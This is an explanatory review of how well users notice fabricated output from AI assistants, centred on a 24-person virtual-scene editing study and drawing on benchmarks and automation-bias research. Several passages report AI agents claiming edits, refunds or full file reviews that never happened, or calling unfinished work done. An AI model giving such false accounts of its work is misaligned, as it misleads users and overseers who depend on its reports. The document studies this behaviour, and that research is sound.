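# Why busy users miss fabricated output from AI assistants, and whether their own reports can detect it

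## What does it mean to notice a fabricated output, and how is noticing measured?

AI assistants built on large language models, such as chatbots and coding agents, sometimes produce text that is plausible but false, or report actions that never took place. Psychologists and human-computer interaction researchers study how often users notice these fabrications and whether busy users notice them less often. "Noticing" can mean several things. A user might have a vague doubt and do nothing about it, or find the error but forget it by the time a researcher asks.

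Chen and Kristensson (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Confabulations and the Perception-Reality Gap*, asked 24 people wearing headsets to edit virtual scenes by speaking to an assistant that ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The assistant returned a text message for the user and, when an edit was needed, a separate list of changes for the software to apply to the scene. One participant, P10, received a message confirming that a chair was gone, but the chair was still there. P10 could discover this only by looking at the scene, not by reading the message more closely.

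### What counts as a fabricated output, and how common it is

Fabricated output is plausible content, or a claimed action, that is unsupported by the facts, the source or the state of the task. Most of the literature calls it hallucination. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, defines AI hallucinations as outputs that appear plausible but contain fabricated or inaccurate information, and stresses that they involve no intent to deceive. Chen and Kristensson prefer "confabulation" because the word does not suggest that the system is conscious. Their category is wider than P10's case suggests and includes any edit that conflicts with the user's instruction or with common sense about space, such as an armchair that overlaps a table. Of the 437 faulty exchanges in their logs, 299 involved placement errors. False claims about actions were rarer. In 9 exchanges the assistant claimed success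 for an edit, deletion or undo that had failed, as with P10's chair, and in 28 it wrongly reported that the requested work was already done and made no change.

The check that would expose a fabrication differs from case to case. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) describes an airline agent that confirmed a $686 refund when the database held no record of one. A customer would have to look at a bank statement to catch that, whereas a reader who doubts a citation has to open the source. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes hallucinations, which are judged against the input or world knowledge, from "overclaims", which are judged against the agent's own record of what it did. Both look alike to the person reading the message, so a single term can cover them.

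There is no general rate of fabrication, partly because each benchmark divides by something different. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a test of 6,000 factual questions, can produce two very different rates from the same answers. In September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67% of the questions correctly and had an index score of 43. The index, as Artificial Analysis (2025) explained at its launch, adds a point for each correct answer, subtracts one for each incorrect answer and gives nothing for abstaining. The model must therefore have answered about 24% of the questions incorrectly (67 − 43). The benchmark's official "hallucination rate", however, divides wrong answers by all responses that were not correct, which makes it roughly 24 out of 33, or 73%.

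AI assistants make more errors on harder questions. *HalluHard* (2026), a benchmark of 950 deliberately difficult conversations about law, research, medicine and coding, found that Claude Opus 4.5, now an older model, had a hallucination rate of more than 30% with web search and 60% without. Assistants do better on everyday matters. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact put the same 22 questions to five popular chatbots every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. The answers were generally right, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, but the wrong ones came in the same confident tone.

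For claimed actions, the best current figures come from Smyth and colleagues, who gave twelve models five file-review tasks and compared each final report with the log of files the agent had opened. One line unique to a file was enough for the file to count, but even by this lenient standard, agents touched every file in only 32.1% of 1,140 runs. The final report falsely claimed a complete review in 35.9% of all runs, and in another 18.7% it didn't mention that the review was incomplete. These omissions are misleading but not fabricated, so a model's results depend on whether they are counted along with false claims. Grok-4.6, for example, made an explicit false claim in 8 runs out of 100 and failed to mention an incomplete review in 54.

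Advani's numbers for customer service are lower. Of 9,876 simulated conversations, 616 ended with a confirmation of something that had not happened, about 6% of all conversations and 36% of the failed ones. These runs did not include the newest models of 2026, and there are signs of improvement since. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the older GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra on coding tasks. However, OpenAI ran this test on its own models and chose the tasks to provoke dishonest reports, so the result is weak evidence of the rate in ordinary use.

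### The steps from exposure to report

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, separate three things that studies of AI advice often treat as one. Skepticism is recognising that a response may be inaccurate or may need checking. Verification is checking it against one or more other sources, and it has two layers, because a person can attempt a check without finding the error. Reliance is whether the response affects the person's decision. Adding the steps before and after these gives the full path: exposure, suspicion, verification, detection, a change of decision and a report. The order is not strict. For example, seeing a chair in plain view can correct a false message that nobody doubted. A user can also stop at any step.

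In the simplest failure, the user never becomes suspicious. P10 reads that the chair is gone, believes it and turns to the next object. But users also fairly often suspect an error and don't check it. For example, an office worker with ten minutes left might think a figure looks odd and paste it into the report anyway. Blanchard and colleagues allow for this case, in which users recognise that an answer needs checking and still rely on it.

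Users can also check an output and still miss the error. *HalluHard* distinguishes whether a cited source exists from whether it supports the claim. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that, on research questions, web search reduced Claude Opus 4.5's rate of nonexistent references to 7%, but 29.5% still failed on content. A reader who only confirms that the cited paper exists would miss those content errors. Developers can miss errors in a similar way. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that changed one form, passed a build and reported that all changes were in place, although separate controls on the same page still had the old text boxes. A developer who checked only the changed form would have found it as the agent described and missed the unchanged controls.

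Detection may come too late to matter. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of user-reported failures, found false accounts of completed actions in 679 reports, or 10.3%. One user learned only later that an agent had left one of 15 files untouched. Detection can also leave the decision unchanged, as when a user sees the chair, decides that it hardly matters and accepts the room.

Conversely, a person who distrusts AI in general may reject a false answer without finding any error in it. If a study records only the decision, this rejection will count as good judgement, even though the same person would have rejected a correct answer. Most research is exposed to this problem. The table in Blanchard and colleagues' review lists reliance as a focus of all 18 studies, verification as a focus of six and skepticism as a focus of two.

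Automation bias, a term from research on cockpits and control rooms, is the tendency to rely on a system's output instead of checking for oneself. The bias leads to errors of commission, where the person follows a wrong output, and errors of omission, where the person assumes nothing is wrong because the system didn't flag a problem. A false claim of complete review encourages errors of omission. Smyth and colleagues planted defects in their files, and agents that falsely claimed to have read everything missed those defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read everything.

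Finally, a user may detect a fabrication, act on it and never report it, sometimes because the form doesn't list that kind of error. Chen and Kristensson chose the error types for their questionnaire before they knew which errors would occur, and no item matched a falsely claimed deletion. P10 may have noticed immediately that the chair was still there, but had no matching box to tick.

### Cognitive load and error load

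Cognitive load is the share of a person's attention and working memory that current tasks take up. An experimenter can raise it for some participants by giving them a second task, such as remembering a string of digits, by interrupting them, or by setting a time limit. If those participants are chosen at random, the groups should otherwise be alike, so a difference in how many fabrications they catch is evidence that the added load caused it.

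The alternative is to measure the load people happen to feel. The usual instrument is the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire from the 1980s on which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. Chen and Kristensson gave it to participants after each scene and averaged the ratings on a scale from 1 to 10. They did not manipulate load, and every participant had the same four-minute limit per trial. This kind of rating does not establish the direction of causation. Fabrications are frustrating and take effort to repair, so a session may be rated as demanding because it contained many errors.

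Error load is the number of errors a person meets in a session. It can rise while cognitive load stays the same. A lawyer with a free afternoon and a memo containing twenty false citations has a high error load but perhaps a low cognitive load, while a nurse who reads one wrong dose in an emergency has a low error load and a high cognitive load. The distinction matters for Chen and Kristensson's best-known claim, that awareness of errors "saturates" under load, meaning that the number of errors people perceive stops rising, or stops tracking the actual number, once load is high. Much of their evidence concerns what they call "confabulation load", which is error load, so it doesn't follow from that evidence that busy people miss more errors.

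### Telling good detection from frequent complaint

The detection rate, H, is the share of actual errors that the user identifies. The false alarm rate, F, is the share of correct outputs that the user calls wrong. Both are needed because a user who calls every output wrong will catch every fabrication. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks such as spotting a faint blip on a radar screen, combines the two rates into one measure of how well the user tells errors from correct outputs and another of how willing the user is to call an output wrong.

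The standard model assumes that each output gives the user some impression of wrongness. Impressions of correct outputs vary around an average of 0 in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Fabricated outputs give impressions with the same spread around a higher average, d'. The user calls an output wrong whenever the impression exceeds a threshold, k. If z is the function that turns a proportion into the matching position on the standard bell curve (so that z(0.5) = 0), then z(F) = −k and z(H) = d' − k. Subtracting one from the other removes the threshold:

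d' = z(H) − z(F)

This is sensitivity, the distance between the two curves. The criterion, c, places the threshold relative to the midpoint between them:

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

A positive c means the user is reluctant to call outputs wrong, and a negative c means the user is quick to do so.

If d' drops, the user has become worse at telling fabricated outputs from correct ones. If c drops, the user has become readier to object, and H and F both rise. A drop in H could mean that the user discriminates less well or simply objects less. A drop in F could mean that the user has become more discerning or has stopped complaining. An experiment on workload that reports only the detection rate therefore cannot show whether workload changed users' ability to discriminate or their readiness to object.

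The same quantities determine how many errors a user will report. Suppose a session contains N outputs, of which E are fabricated. The expected number of reported errors is

R = H × E + F × (N − E)

where the first term counts real catches and the second counts false alarms. Take 100 outputs with 20 fabrications, and a user with H = 0.5 and F = 0.125. The user catches 10 fabrications, wrongly accuses 10 of the 80 correct outputs, and reports 20 errors. The total is exactly right, yet half the fabrications got through and half the complaints were mistaken. Sensitivity here is about 1.15. In general the total comes out right whenever false alarms happen to equal misses, which can occur at almost any level of skill.

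The table compares this user with two others who catch fewer fabrications, for different reasons.

| User | H | F | d' | c | Errors reported (of 20 actual) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.125 | 1.15 | 0.58 | 20 |
| More reluctant to object | 0.31 | 0.05 | 1.15 | 1.07 | about 10 |
| Less able to discriminate | 0.31 | 0.125 | 0.65 | 0.82 | about 16 |

The second and third users miss the same number of fabrications, but only the second can still tell fabricated output from genuine output as well as before. The second user's report is also the least accurate.

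To compute any of this, a researcher needs a record of which outputs were wrong. Chen and Kristensson reviewed all 1,612 exchanges by hand, comparing the spoken command, the message and a replay of the edit. This gave them an actual count of errors to compare with the perceived count, which is the number the user reports. They call the difference between the two, in number and in type, the perception-reality gap. Their "detection rate", however, is the proportion of participants encountering a type of error who later named it. Someone who encountered ten misplaced buildings and ticked the box once counts as a full success. These rates can't be used in the formulas above, which need a judgement on each output.

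Users can supply that judgement only by flagging an output when they see it. Each flag can be matched with the record, but asking for flags also prompts people to look for errors. OpenAI tests factual accuracy on ChatGPT conversations that users flagged as containing errors, but a set collected from the public in this way can't include errors that nobody noticed.

The second kind of self-report, a count given afterwards, provides only R and also depends on memory. The third kind is overall confidence, a rating of how far the person trusted the system or felt in control of the result. It doesn't include a count of errors. It also can't measure metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well a person's confidence separates their correct judgements from their wrong ones, because that requires a rating for each judgement. Blanchard and colleagues class confidence and satisfaction as retrospective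 appraisals and warn against treating them as stand-ins for appropriate reliance. They cite a product search experiment in which people found the AI tool more satisfying even when their decisions with it were less accurate.

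## How far do users' own error counts fall short of the true number?

Users in Chen and Kristensson's study reported well under half of the errors that the researchers found in the logs. In a virtual office, the median reported count was 2 and the median true number was 6. In a virtual city, the medians were 4 and 10.5. The study is a small preprint from July 2026, and its data support this undercount much better than they support the claim that awareness "saturates" under load.

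### Three scenes and a questionnaire

The 24 participants, aged 20 to 52, were not expert designers, although half had a good deal of experience with 3D software or video games. Each worked in three scenes, in an order that varied between participants. In the loft, they changed the colours and materials of a living room to suit a description such as "warm cozy" or "sea blue". In the office, they arranged furniture in a marked region to match a picture. In the city, they filled a marked district with buildings to make it residential, commercial or industrial. They chose their own commands and, after a short practice, had two trials of up to four minutes in each scene.

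After each scene, participants estimated how many errors they had met across both trials, used a prepared list to tick the types they had noticed, and rated disruption, trust and workload. Each count therefore covered at most the previous eight minutes. From the second scene on, participants also knew they would be asked about errors, so they had more reason to watch for them than most people who use an assistant at work.

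The 437 faulty exchanges made up 27.1% of the total. The researchers sorted the errors into nine types. Some exchanges received more than one label, so the numbers in the table add up to slightly more than 437.

| Error type | Example | Loft | Office | City |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong placement | A building stands on a road | 0 | 76 | 223 |
| Wrong frame of reference | An object moves backward when the user says "forward" | 0 | 28 | 5 |
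| Wrong orientation | Chairs fail to face each other | 0 | 13 | 1 |
| Undisclosed guess at a command | The assistant acts on half a sentence without asking for the rest | 23 | 6 | 4 |
| Undisclosed lack of information | New buildings collide with ones the model had no data on | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Wrong colour or style | "Warm but darker" produces grey | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong set of objects | Chairs appear, but not the table requested with them | 4 | 11 | 0 |
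| False claim about the scene | The assistant replies that an unfinished edit is already done | 4 | 7 | 19 |
| Claimed action that failed | A chair remains after a confirmed deletion | 1 | 8 | 0 |

Some of these errors came from how the researchers connected the model to the scene. For example, the software used the suffix "_st" for semitransparent materials, but the model was never given its meaning. The model treated the suffix as a style name and applied see-through materials to furniture, which caused 20 of the loft's 44 faulty exchanges. In the city, the model received no positions or sizes for buildings that the user had not selected, so it sometimes placed new buildings on top of them. Another application would produce a different mix of errors.

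The mix of errors also differed sharply between the three scenes. Placement errors made up 91% of the faulty exchanges in the city and none of those in the loft, so any comparison between scenes is partly a comparison between kinds of error.

### What users counted

| Measure | Loft | Office | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanges with an error | 44 of 402 (11%) | 149 of 609 (24%) | 244 of 601 (41%) |
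| Median actual count per person | 1 | 6 | 10.5 |
| Median perceived count per person | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Mean NASA-TLX workload (1–10) | 2.88 | 4.13 | 4.76 |
| Rank correlation between actual and perceived counts | .71 | .15 | .30 |
| Mean trust (1–7) | 5.62 | 4.67 | 3.67 |

Chen and Kristensson compared each participant's error count with the log of that participant's session. The participants' counts were significantly lower than the logged counts in all three scenes. The effect was largest in the city and smallest in the loft, where there were few errors to count.

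These totals may even overstate how many errors users caught, because they can include false alarms. Unless users counted several errors as one, the share of errors they caught was no higher than the share they reported.

Still, in the office and in the city, 23 of the 24 users noticed at least one error. They trusted the assistant least in the city, where it made the most errors. They also found the errors there the most disruptive, rating them 5.30 on a scale of 1 to 7, compared with 3.96 in the office and 3.36 in the loft. People can evidently tell that a session is going badly even when they can't say how many errors occurred.

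The answers also contain some noise unrelated to missed errors. In the loft, 14 participants rated how disruptive the errors were, a question meant only for those who had noticed any. But a median count of 0 means that at least 13 of the 24 participants counted none. If everyone gave a count, at least three people must have noticed errors but reported a count of zero.

### Which errors users recognised

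Chen and Kristensson matched placement, frame-of-reference and orientation errors to a single spatial item on the questionnaire. In the office, 19 of the 23 people who encountered one of these errors reported it (83%), and in the city 21 of 24 did (88%). A smaller share reported errors of interpretation, where the assistant guessed what a command meant without saying so. In the loft 7 of 12 people reported them (58%), and in the office 2 of 6 did (33%). The other error types on the questionnaire each affected at most three people in any scene, too few for the rates to mean much.

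Chen and Kristensson attribute the difference to what users could see and what they could compare it with. Users can see at a glance that a building on a road is wrong. A grey sofa in a "warm cozy" room might be an error or a matter of taste, and users in the loft had no picture of the intended result to check it against.

That is plausible, but the percentages alone don't establish it, because people had many more chances to notice a spatial error. In the city, each participant met about nine. If a user notices each error with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of noticing at least one out of n is

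1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.2 and n = 9, the chance of noticing at least one error is 87%, almost exactly the city's figure. So a user who overlooks four out of five misplaced buildings would still usually tick the box. In the loft, the affected participants met only about two interpretation errors each, so to reach 58% they would have to notice each one about 35% of the time. By this estimate, they were better at spotting a silent guess than city users were at spotting a misplaced building. The assumption of independence is crude, because someone who overlooks one building on a road may overlook the next for the same reason. But the high reporting rates for spatial errors are compatible with users missing most of them.

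### Missing objects that were not missing

In the city, 11 of 24 participants (46%) reported that the assistant had failed to create an object they had asked for, but the researchers found no such omission in the city logs.

False "already done" claims may explain part of this. The assistant made 28 such claims, 18 of them in the city, where they typically followed a misplacement. A user asks for a building inside the district, and it lands outside. When the user asks the assistant to move it in, the assistant treats the earlier placement as correct, replies that the building is already there and changes nothing. A user who looks at the district, finds no building and gets this reply has good reason to think the building doesn't exist. Six of the 11 participants had at least one such exchange. According to the researchers' session notes, some people simply didn't find buildings that had landed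 outside the district or among those already standing there.

The explanation is tentative because five of the 11 never received a false "already done" claim, and the other six are strong evidence only if such claims were rarer among the 13 participants who did not report missing objects. If it is right, these users had noticed a real problem but misdescribed it, perhaps because the questionnaire had no matching item.

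Similar misdescriptions may explain some smaller numbers. Seven of 21 people in the city and three of 18 in the office reported that the assistant had misinterpreted them when the log contained no such error. Chen and Kristensson suggest that people later attribute a conspicuous failure to a misunderstanding. A "false alarm" in this study is therefore a person who named a type of error they hadn't met, not necessarily one who rejected a correct edit.

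### Does awareness saturate?

Users' perceived error counts kept rising at high error loads, which suggests that their awareness did not level off. From the loft to the office, the median actual count rose by 5 and the median perceived count by 2. From the office to the city, the actual count rose by 4.5 and the perceived count by 2 again, from 2 to 4. Perceived counts differed significantly between every pair of scenes, and amounted to 33% of actual counts in the office and 38% in the city.

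Chen and Kristensson are right that the gap grows. Subtracting the medians gives about 4 missed errors in the office and 6.5 in the city. But the gap would grow with the number of errors even if users' awareness stayed the same. Someone who always reports 40% of errors will miss 6 out of 10 and 12 out of 20.

Three medians can't rule out saturation either. A building on a road may be easier to see than two overlapping chairs, and this could have offset a decline in attention as the number of errors grew. To separate the effect of visibility from that of saturation, a researcher would have to vary the number of errors while keeping their type and the scene the same.

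#### The evidence from individual users

The main support for saturation is a rank correlation, which measures whether the people who met the most errors also reported the most. It is 1 if the two orderings agree perfectly and around 0 if they are unrelated. In the loft the correlation was .71 and statistically significant. In the office (.15) and the city (.30) it was not significant, and Chen and Kristensson infer that the number of errors people perceived there was unrelated to the number they met.

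With 24 people, that inference is too strong. A sample of this size can't distinguish a correlation below about .40 from zero at the usual threshold. A confidence interval makes the uncertainty visible by giving the range of true correlations that fit the data reasonably well. Chen and Kristensson report none, so the intervals here are a calculation from their published correlations. The formula, which appears in *An introduction to new robust linear and monotonic correlation coefficients*, first stretches the correlation r onto a scale where its sampling error is roughly bell-shaped:

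artanh(r) ± 1.96 × √[(1 + r²/2) / (n − 3)]

Applying tanh to both ends turns them back into correlations. With n = 24, the approximate 95% intervals are:

| Scene | Published correlation | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Loft | .71 | .39 to .88 |
| Office | .15 | −.27 to .52 |
| City | .30 | −.13 to .63 |

The office data are thus compatible with no relationship at all, but also with a fairly strong one. The same goes for the city.

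For comparison, *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) pooled 66 comparisons between people's own reports of their phone, internet and other media use and the logs of that use, and found an average correlation of .38. This is well within the intervals for the office and the city. A study with 24 participants would find a true correlation of .38 significant slightly less than half the time. People in the two harder scenes may have tracked errors about as poorly as people track their own phone use, and the data give no reason to think they did worse.

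Showing that the correlation fell after the loft requires a direct test of the difference between the two correlations. Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, warn against inferring a difference without one. They show two groups of 20 people with almost the same relationship between two variables, where only one group's correlation is statistically significant. *cocor*, a paper on comparing correlations, is also clear that the difference must be tested directly.

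The published numbers allow a rough version of that test, which treats the scenes as though different people had worked in each. It gives a p-value of about .025 for the difference between loft and office, and about .08 for the difference between loft and city. Neither is below .05 after correction for the three possible comparisons between scenes. A proper test would need the raw data, because the same 24 people worked in all three scenes, and it could come out either way. Tracking may well have been better in the loft, but the evidence that it collapsed in the other two scenes is weak.

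The loft's correlation is also unusual. More than half the participants there counted no errors, and the median participant met only one. A high correlation here can come largely from separating people who met hardly any errors from people who met several, which is easier than counting ten errors in the city.

#### Differences between people and changes within a person

The correlation between errors met and errors reported can be weak across users even when each user's reports rise reliably with the errors they meet. Suppose one user reports every third error and another reports every sixth. If the first meets 6 errors and the second meets 12, both will report 2. Comparing the two users would show no connection between errors met and errors reported, although each would have reported more had they met more.

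Chen and Kristensson's data can be used to check this because everyone worked in all three scenes. They used a Friedman test, which ranks each person's three counts and tests whether the order is consistent across people. The result can be converted into Kendall's W, a measure of agreement that runs from 0 (no common order) to 1 (everyone has the same order). By this conversion, which is not in the paper, W is about 0.68 for the actual counts and 0.62 for the perceived ones, so users' reports ordered the scenes almost as consistently as the logs did. Some users may have inferred a high number from a general impression that the city had gone badly, but even then their reports would have reflected the errors.

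### Why the study cannot blame a busy mind

In their introduction, Chen and Kristensson attribute saturation to cognitive load, but their study can't separate cognitive load from error load. Task difficulty, the number of errors and workload ratings were all lowest in the loft and highest in the city.

The workload ratings don't fit the claim very well in any case. Participants rated the loft as significantly less demanding than the other two scenes. Their ratings of the office and the city did not differ significantly, even though the median number of errors was 75% higher in the city. The loft also had a different kind of task and almost entirely different errors.

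The workload was not especially high either. Even the city's average of 4.76 is below the scale's midpoint of 5.5. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Analyzing Multimodal Interaction Strategies for LLM-Assisted Manipulation of 3D Scenes* (Chen, Grubert and Kristensson, 2024), 12 people used GPT-4o to recolour and re-cover the furniture in a virtual room. They had no time limit, took about 11 minutes over their first task, and rated its workload at 3.97 on the same scale. The city's rating was less than one point higher. If attention does fail under heavy load, the city task may not have been demanding enough for that to happen.

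The average score also hides what users found hard. *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies* (2025) repeats a warning that a combined NASA-TLX score can obscure the factors behind it, since a slow interface may mainly frustrate people while a complicated task makes them think harder. In the city, part of the rating may reflect annoyance at buildings that kept landing on roads.

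### Other reasons for a low count

A user can also report fewer errors than the log contains without having overlooked any. The most important possible reason is that the researchers counted faulty exchanges, while users may have counted problems. For example, a participant might ask for a shop, and the assistant places it on a road. When asked to move it, the assistant puts it on another road. After a third command it puts the shop outside the district, and after a fourth it replies that the shop is already in place. The log would then contain four errors, but the participant might remember only one problem, the misplaced shop.

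If users merged errors in this way, they could have reported these numbers while overlooking few errors. By the medians, there were 3 actual errors for every perceived one in the office and 2.6 in the city. A user who noticed everything but grouped the failed attempts in threes would have reported roughly the same totals. Merging could account for a good part of the gap, although probably not every user did this, and it can't explain why people overlooked buildings entirely. Researchers could test this by recounting the log by problem instead of by exchange.

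Users may also have had a more lenient idea of what counts as an error. Chen and Kristensson's definition is broad enough to include a chair that slightly overlaps a table. The choice of definition can greatly change an error count. *One note in three* (2026) examined three AI scribes, which draft a doctor's notes from a recorded consultation. When the researchers changed only the standard of review, the share of notes with a flagged error rose from 28% to 97%. No comparable figure exists for the virtual scenes, but the "actual count" there depends on one particular definition, which the participants may not have shared.

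Memory also distorts users' counts. In an experiment in *The Impact of Attention on Judgments of Frequency and Duration*, people saw items two, four or eight times and then estimated how often each had appeared. Their estimates rose with the true frequency in every condition, but they overestimated the items shown twice, at 3.2 on average, and underestimated those shown eight times. *Self‐truncated sampling produces more moderate covariation judgment* calls this pull towards the middle typical. As a result, a user who noticed each of ten errors as it happened could still report fewer than ten, which on a graph would look much like saturation.

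But poor memory probably doesn't fully explain the undercount. If it pulled reports towards the middle, users should have overestimated in the loft, where errors were rare, but they underestimated there too. Poor recall doesn't generally lower reports, either. In 49 comparisons of average reported and logged media use, Parry and colleagues found 23 overestimates, 23 underestimates and only three reports within 5% of the log.

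The questionnaire had no item for three types of error: false claims about the scene, claimed actions that failed, and errors of colour or style. Participants may have left these out of their totals because nothing on the form suggested that they counted. The missing items could have made much difference only in the loft, where these types accounted for 16 of 45 labels. They accounted for only 19 labels in the city and 15 in the office. Without them, the city still has more than nine errors per person, while participants there reported a median of 4.

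### What survives

Chen and Kristensson conclude that user vigilance is "structurally unreliable as a detection mechanism" and that protection has to come from the system. They acknowledge that they tested a single system in a laboratory and that 24 participants are too few for firm results about each type of error. They don't mention that they did not manipulate load, which weakens their claim about saturation more than the limitations they list.

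The practical conclusion, that users' reports are inadequate as the only safeguard, doesn't depend on that claim. It would hold even if users reported a third of the errors in calm and hectic sessions alike. Users undercounted errors in three quite different tasks, even though they reported within minutes of the events and, in two of the three scenes, the previous questionnaire had told them what to look out for. The true size of the undercount is uncertain because users may have merged errors or defined them differently, but the overlooked buildings show that at least some of it came from failing to notice errors.

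It remains unclear whether individual users lose track as errors multiply. If the true correlation in the city is .30, a study would need about 85 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The study would also have to record users' objections as they arise. Otherwise, errors that users noticed but later forgot or counted together could be mistaken for errors they missed.

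## Does a heavier workload make people miss more AI errors?

People are very good at catching an automated system's failures when watching it is their only task, but they can become much worse when they have other tasks too. However, in an experiment with 120 medical students, neither interruptions nor more complicated work led to more missed errors, and the students who missed errors were under less mental strain than those who caught them. Most of the evidence comes from flight simulators and medical software, and only some from chatbots.

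### Monitoring alone and among other tasks

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, ran two experiments with 40 people on a simple flight simulator. In the first, participants steered with a joystick and managed fuel while an automated system checked the gauges for malfunctions. The system missed some, which participants had to catch themselves. In the second, participants only had to monitor the system.

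*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives more detail on what appears to be the first of these experiments. Each of 24 participants worked through twelve ten-minute blocks, with 16 gauge malfunctions in each block. For some participants the automation was constant, catching either 14 malfunctions in every block or 9 in every block. For the others it alternated between 14 and 9 from one block to the next. When the automation missed a malfunction, the participant had ten seconds to press a key. After that the gauge returned to normal, so a participant who wasn't looking would never know about the miss.

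In the first block, the two groups' detection rates did not differ significantly. In all eleven later blocks, participants with constant automation caught significantly fewer of its failures. The other group's detection rate rose above 80% after the fourth block, while the constant group's stayed low. But when monitoring was the only task, participants caught failures very efficiently whether or not the automation was constant.

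So the other tasks mattered, but workload can't be the whole explanation, because both groups in the first experiment had the same tasks. They also steered and managed fuel equally well, so the participants who caught more failures did not do so by neglecting their other work. In the practice session, before the automation took over the gauges, both groups had even more to do and still had high detection rates. Then a machine took over part of the monitoring, and the researchers told participants to concentrate on steering and fuel, but also that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to supervise it.

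One weakness is that the comparison between monitoring alone and monitoring among other tasks draws on two separate experiments. The 1992 report also gives no false alarm rates, so the constant group may have become less able to recognise a malfunction or may have looked at the gauges less often.

A second experiment in Parasuraman and colleagues' 1992 report varied workload more directly. Another 24 people did the same three tasks, and for most of them a computer took over one task at a time. With a task removed, participants responded to gauge malfunctions faster and may have detected more of them, though the evidence for this was borderline. The benefit faded with practice. The researchers also planted small deviations in the automated task and, after some blocks, asked participants which ones they had noticed. Participants reported 50% of the deviations in steering, 40% in gauge monitoring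 and 25% in fuel management, the most complicated task. Like the reports in Chen and Kristensson's study, these were retrospective and fell well short of the true number.

### Prescribing with wrong alerts

Checking a prescription takes longer than glancing at a gauge, so it is a closer parallel to checking a chatbot's answer. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) asked 120 medical students in their last two years of study to prescribe medicines for nine fictional patients. Each patient's list included one medicine that was dangerous for that patient. The software gave correct alerts for three patients and no alerts for another three. For the remaining three, it failed to flag the dangerous medicine and warned against a safe one instead. The researchers told students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check them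 against a drug reference built into the software.

The simple scenarios had three medicines and three other facts about the patient, such as an allergy or a test result, while the complex ones had eight medicines and nine other facts. In some of the simple scenarios, the software interrupted students while they were reading the drug reference and made them calculate a dose, which required keeping three pieces of information in mind.

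| Scenario | Missed the dangerous medicine: no alerts | Missed it: correct alerts | Missed it: wrong alerts | Withheld the safe medicine: wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 46% | 8% | 79% | 69% |
| Simple, with an interruption | 55% | 8% | 79% | 59% |
| Complex | 48% | 9% | 75% | 64% |

In the simple scenarios, wrong alerts raised the share of students who missed the dangerous medicine from 46% to 79%, even though the students could have found the error in the drug reference. Interruptions and complexity did not significantly change how often wrong alerts misled them.

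Lyell and colleagues planned their study to detect differences of 25 percentage points or more, so it could have missed smaller ones. The published results allow a more precise estimate for complexity, however. When the alerts were wrong, 95 students missed the dangerous medicine in the simple scenario and 90 in the complex one. The reported p-value of .46 implies that 17 students missed it only in the simple scenario and 12 only in the complex one. The approximate 95% interval for the effect of complexity therefore runs from 13 percentage points fewer misses to 5 points more. Complexity is unlikely to have greatly increased misses in this experiment, although the miss rate was already 79% in the simple scenario and had limited room to rise.

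The evidence on interruptions is weaker. Without alerts, interrupted students missed 9 percentage points more of the errors, and a study of this size could easily fail to confirm an effect that large. The interruption was also mild, because it happened once per scenario and half-finished orders stayed on the screen, so students could see where they had stopped. Lyell and colleagues acknowledge that more demanding competing tasks in a real clinic might have produced a different result.

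Complexity did have one significant effect. When there were no alerts, 15 students withheld a particular safe medicine in the complex scenario, compared with 4 in the simple one. If withholding it counts as a false alarm, sensitivity (d') was about 1.9 in the simple scenario and 1.2 in the complex one. By that measure, students were worse at telling dangerous medicines from safe ones in the complex scenario, although they caught almost the same share of dangerous ones. But a student with eight medicines to enter may also forget one. Across the experiment, students left out 169 medicines for reasons unrelated to the planted errors, so forgetfulness could explain some or all of the apparent drop in sensitivity.

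### The students who missed errors were under less strain

Lyell and colleagues suspected that their simple and complex scenarios had been too similar to produce different error rates. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera examined the students' cognitive load in a second analysis of the experiment, published in 2018. As they recount in a third analysis, *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019), students had found the complex scenarios significantly more demanding. The extra medicines and facts had therefore raised cognitive load without raising the number of errors due to automation bias.

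The second analysis also tested whether high load caused these errors. Students who missed dangerous medicines (errors of omission) were under significantly less load than the others, the opposite of what we would expect if high load were the cause. Students who followed a false warning and withheld a safe medicine did not differ in load from those who prescribed it.

The 2019 analysis suggests why. The software had recorded which drug references each student opened and for how long. Fewer students opened the reference for the dangerous medicine when they had wrong alerts than when they had none, and those who didn't open it missed the error more often. Students who missed errors also spent 24.7% of their time reading references, compared with 28.4% for those who caught them. Since they did less checking, it makes sense that they experienced less load.

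Students also checked less thoroughly in the complex scenarios. When they used the references at all, they spent 33.6% of their time on them in simple scenarios and 19.5% in complex ones. The median time was 2 minutes 45 seconds for a simple scenario and 5 minutes 25 seconds for a complex one, so students read references for about 55 seconds and 63 seconds respectively. Simple scenarios had three medicines and complex ones had eight, which works out to about 18 seconds and 8 seconds per medicine. These figures are rough because they combine averages with medians, but students seem to have spent about a minute checking regardless of how much there was to check, though no time limit forced them to stop.

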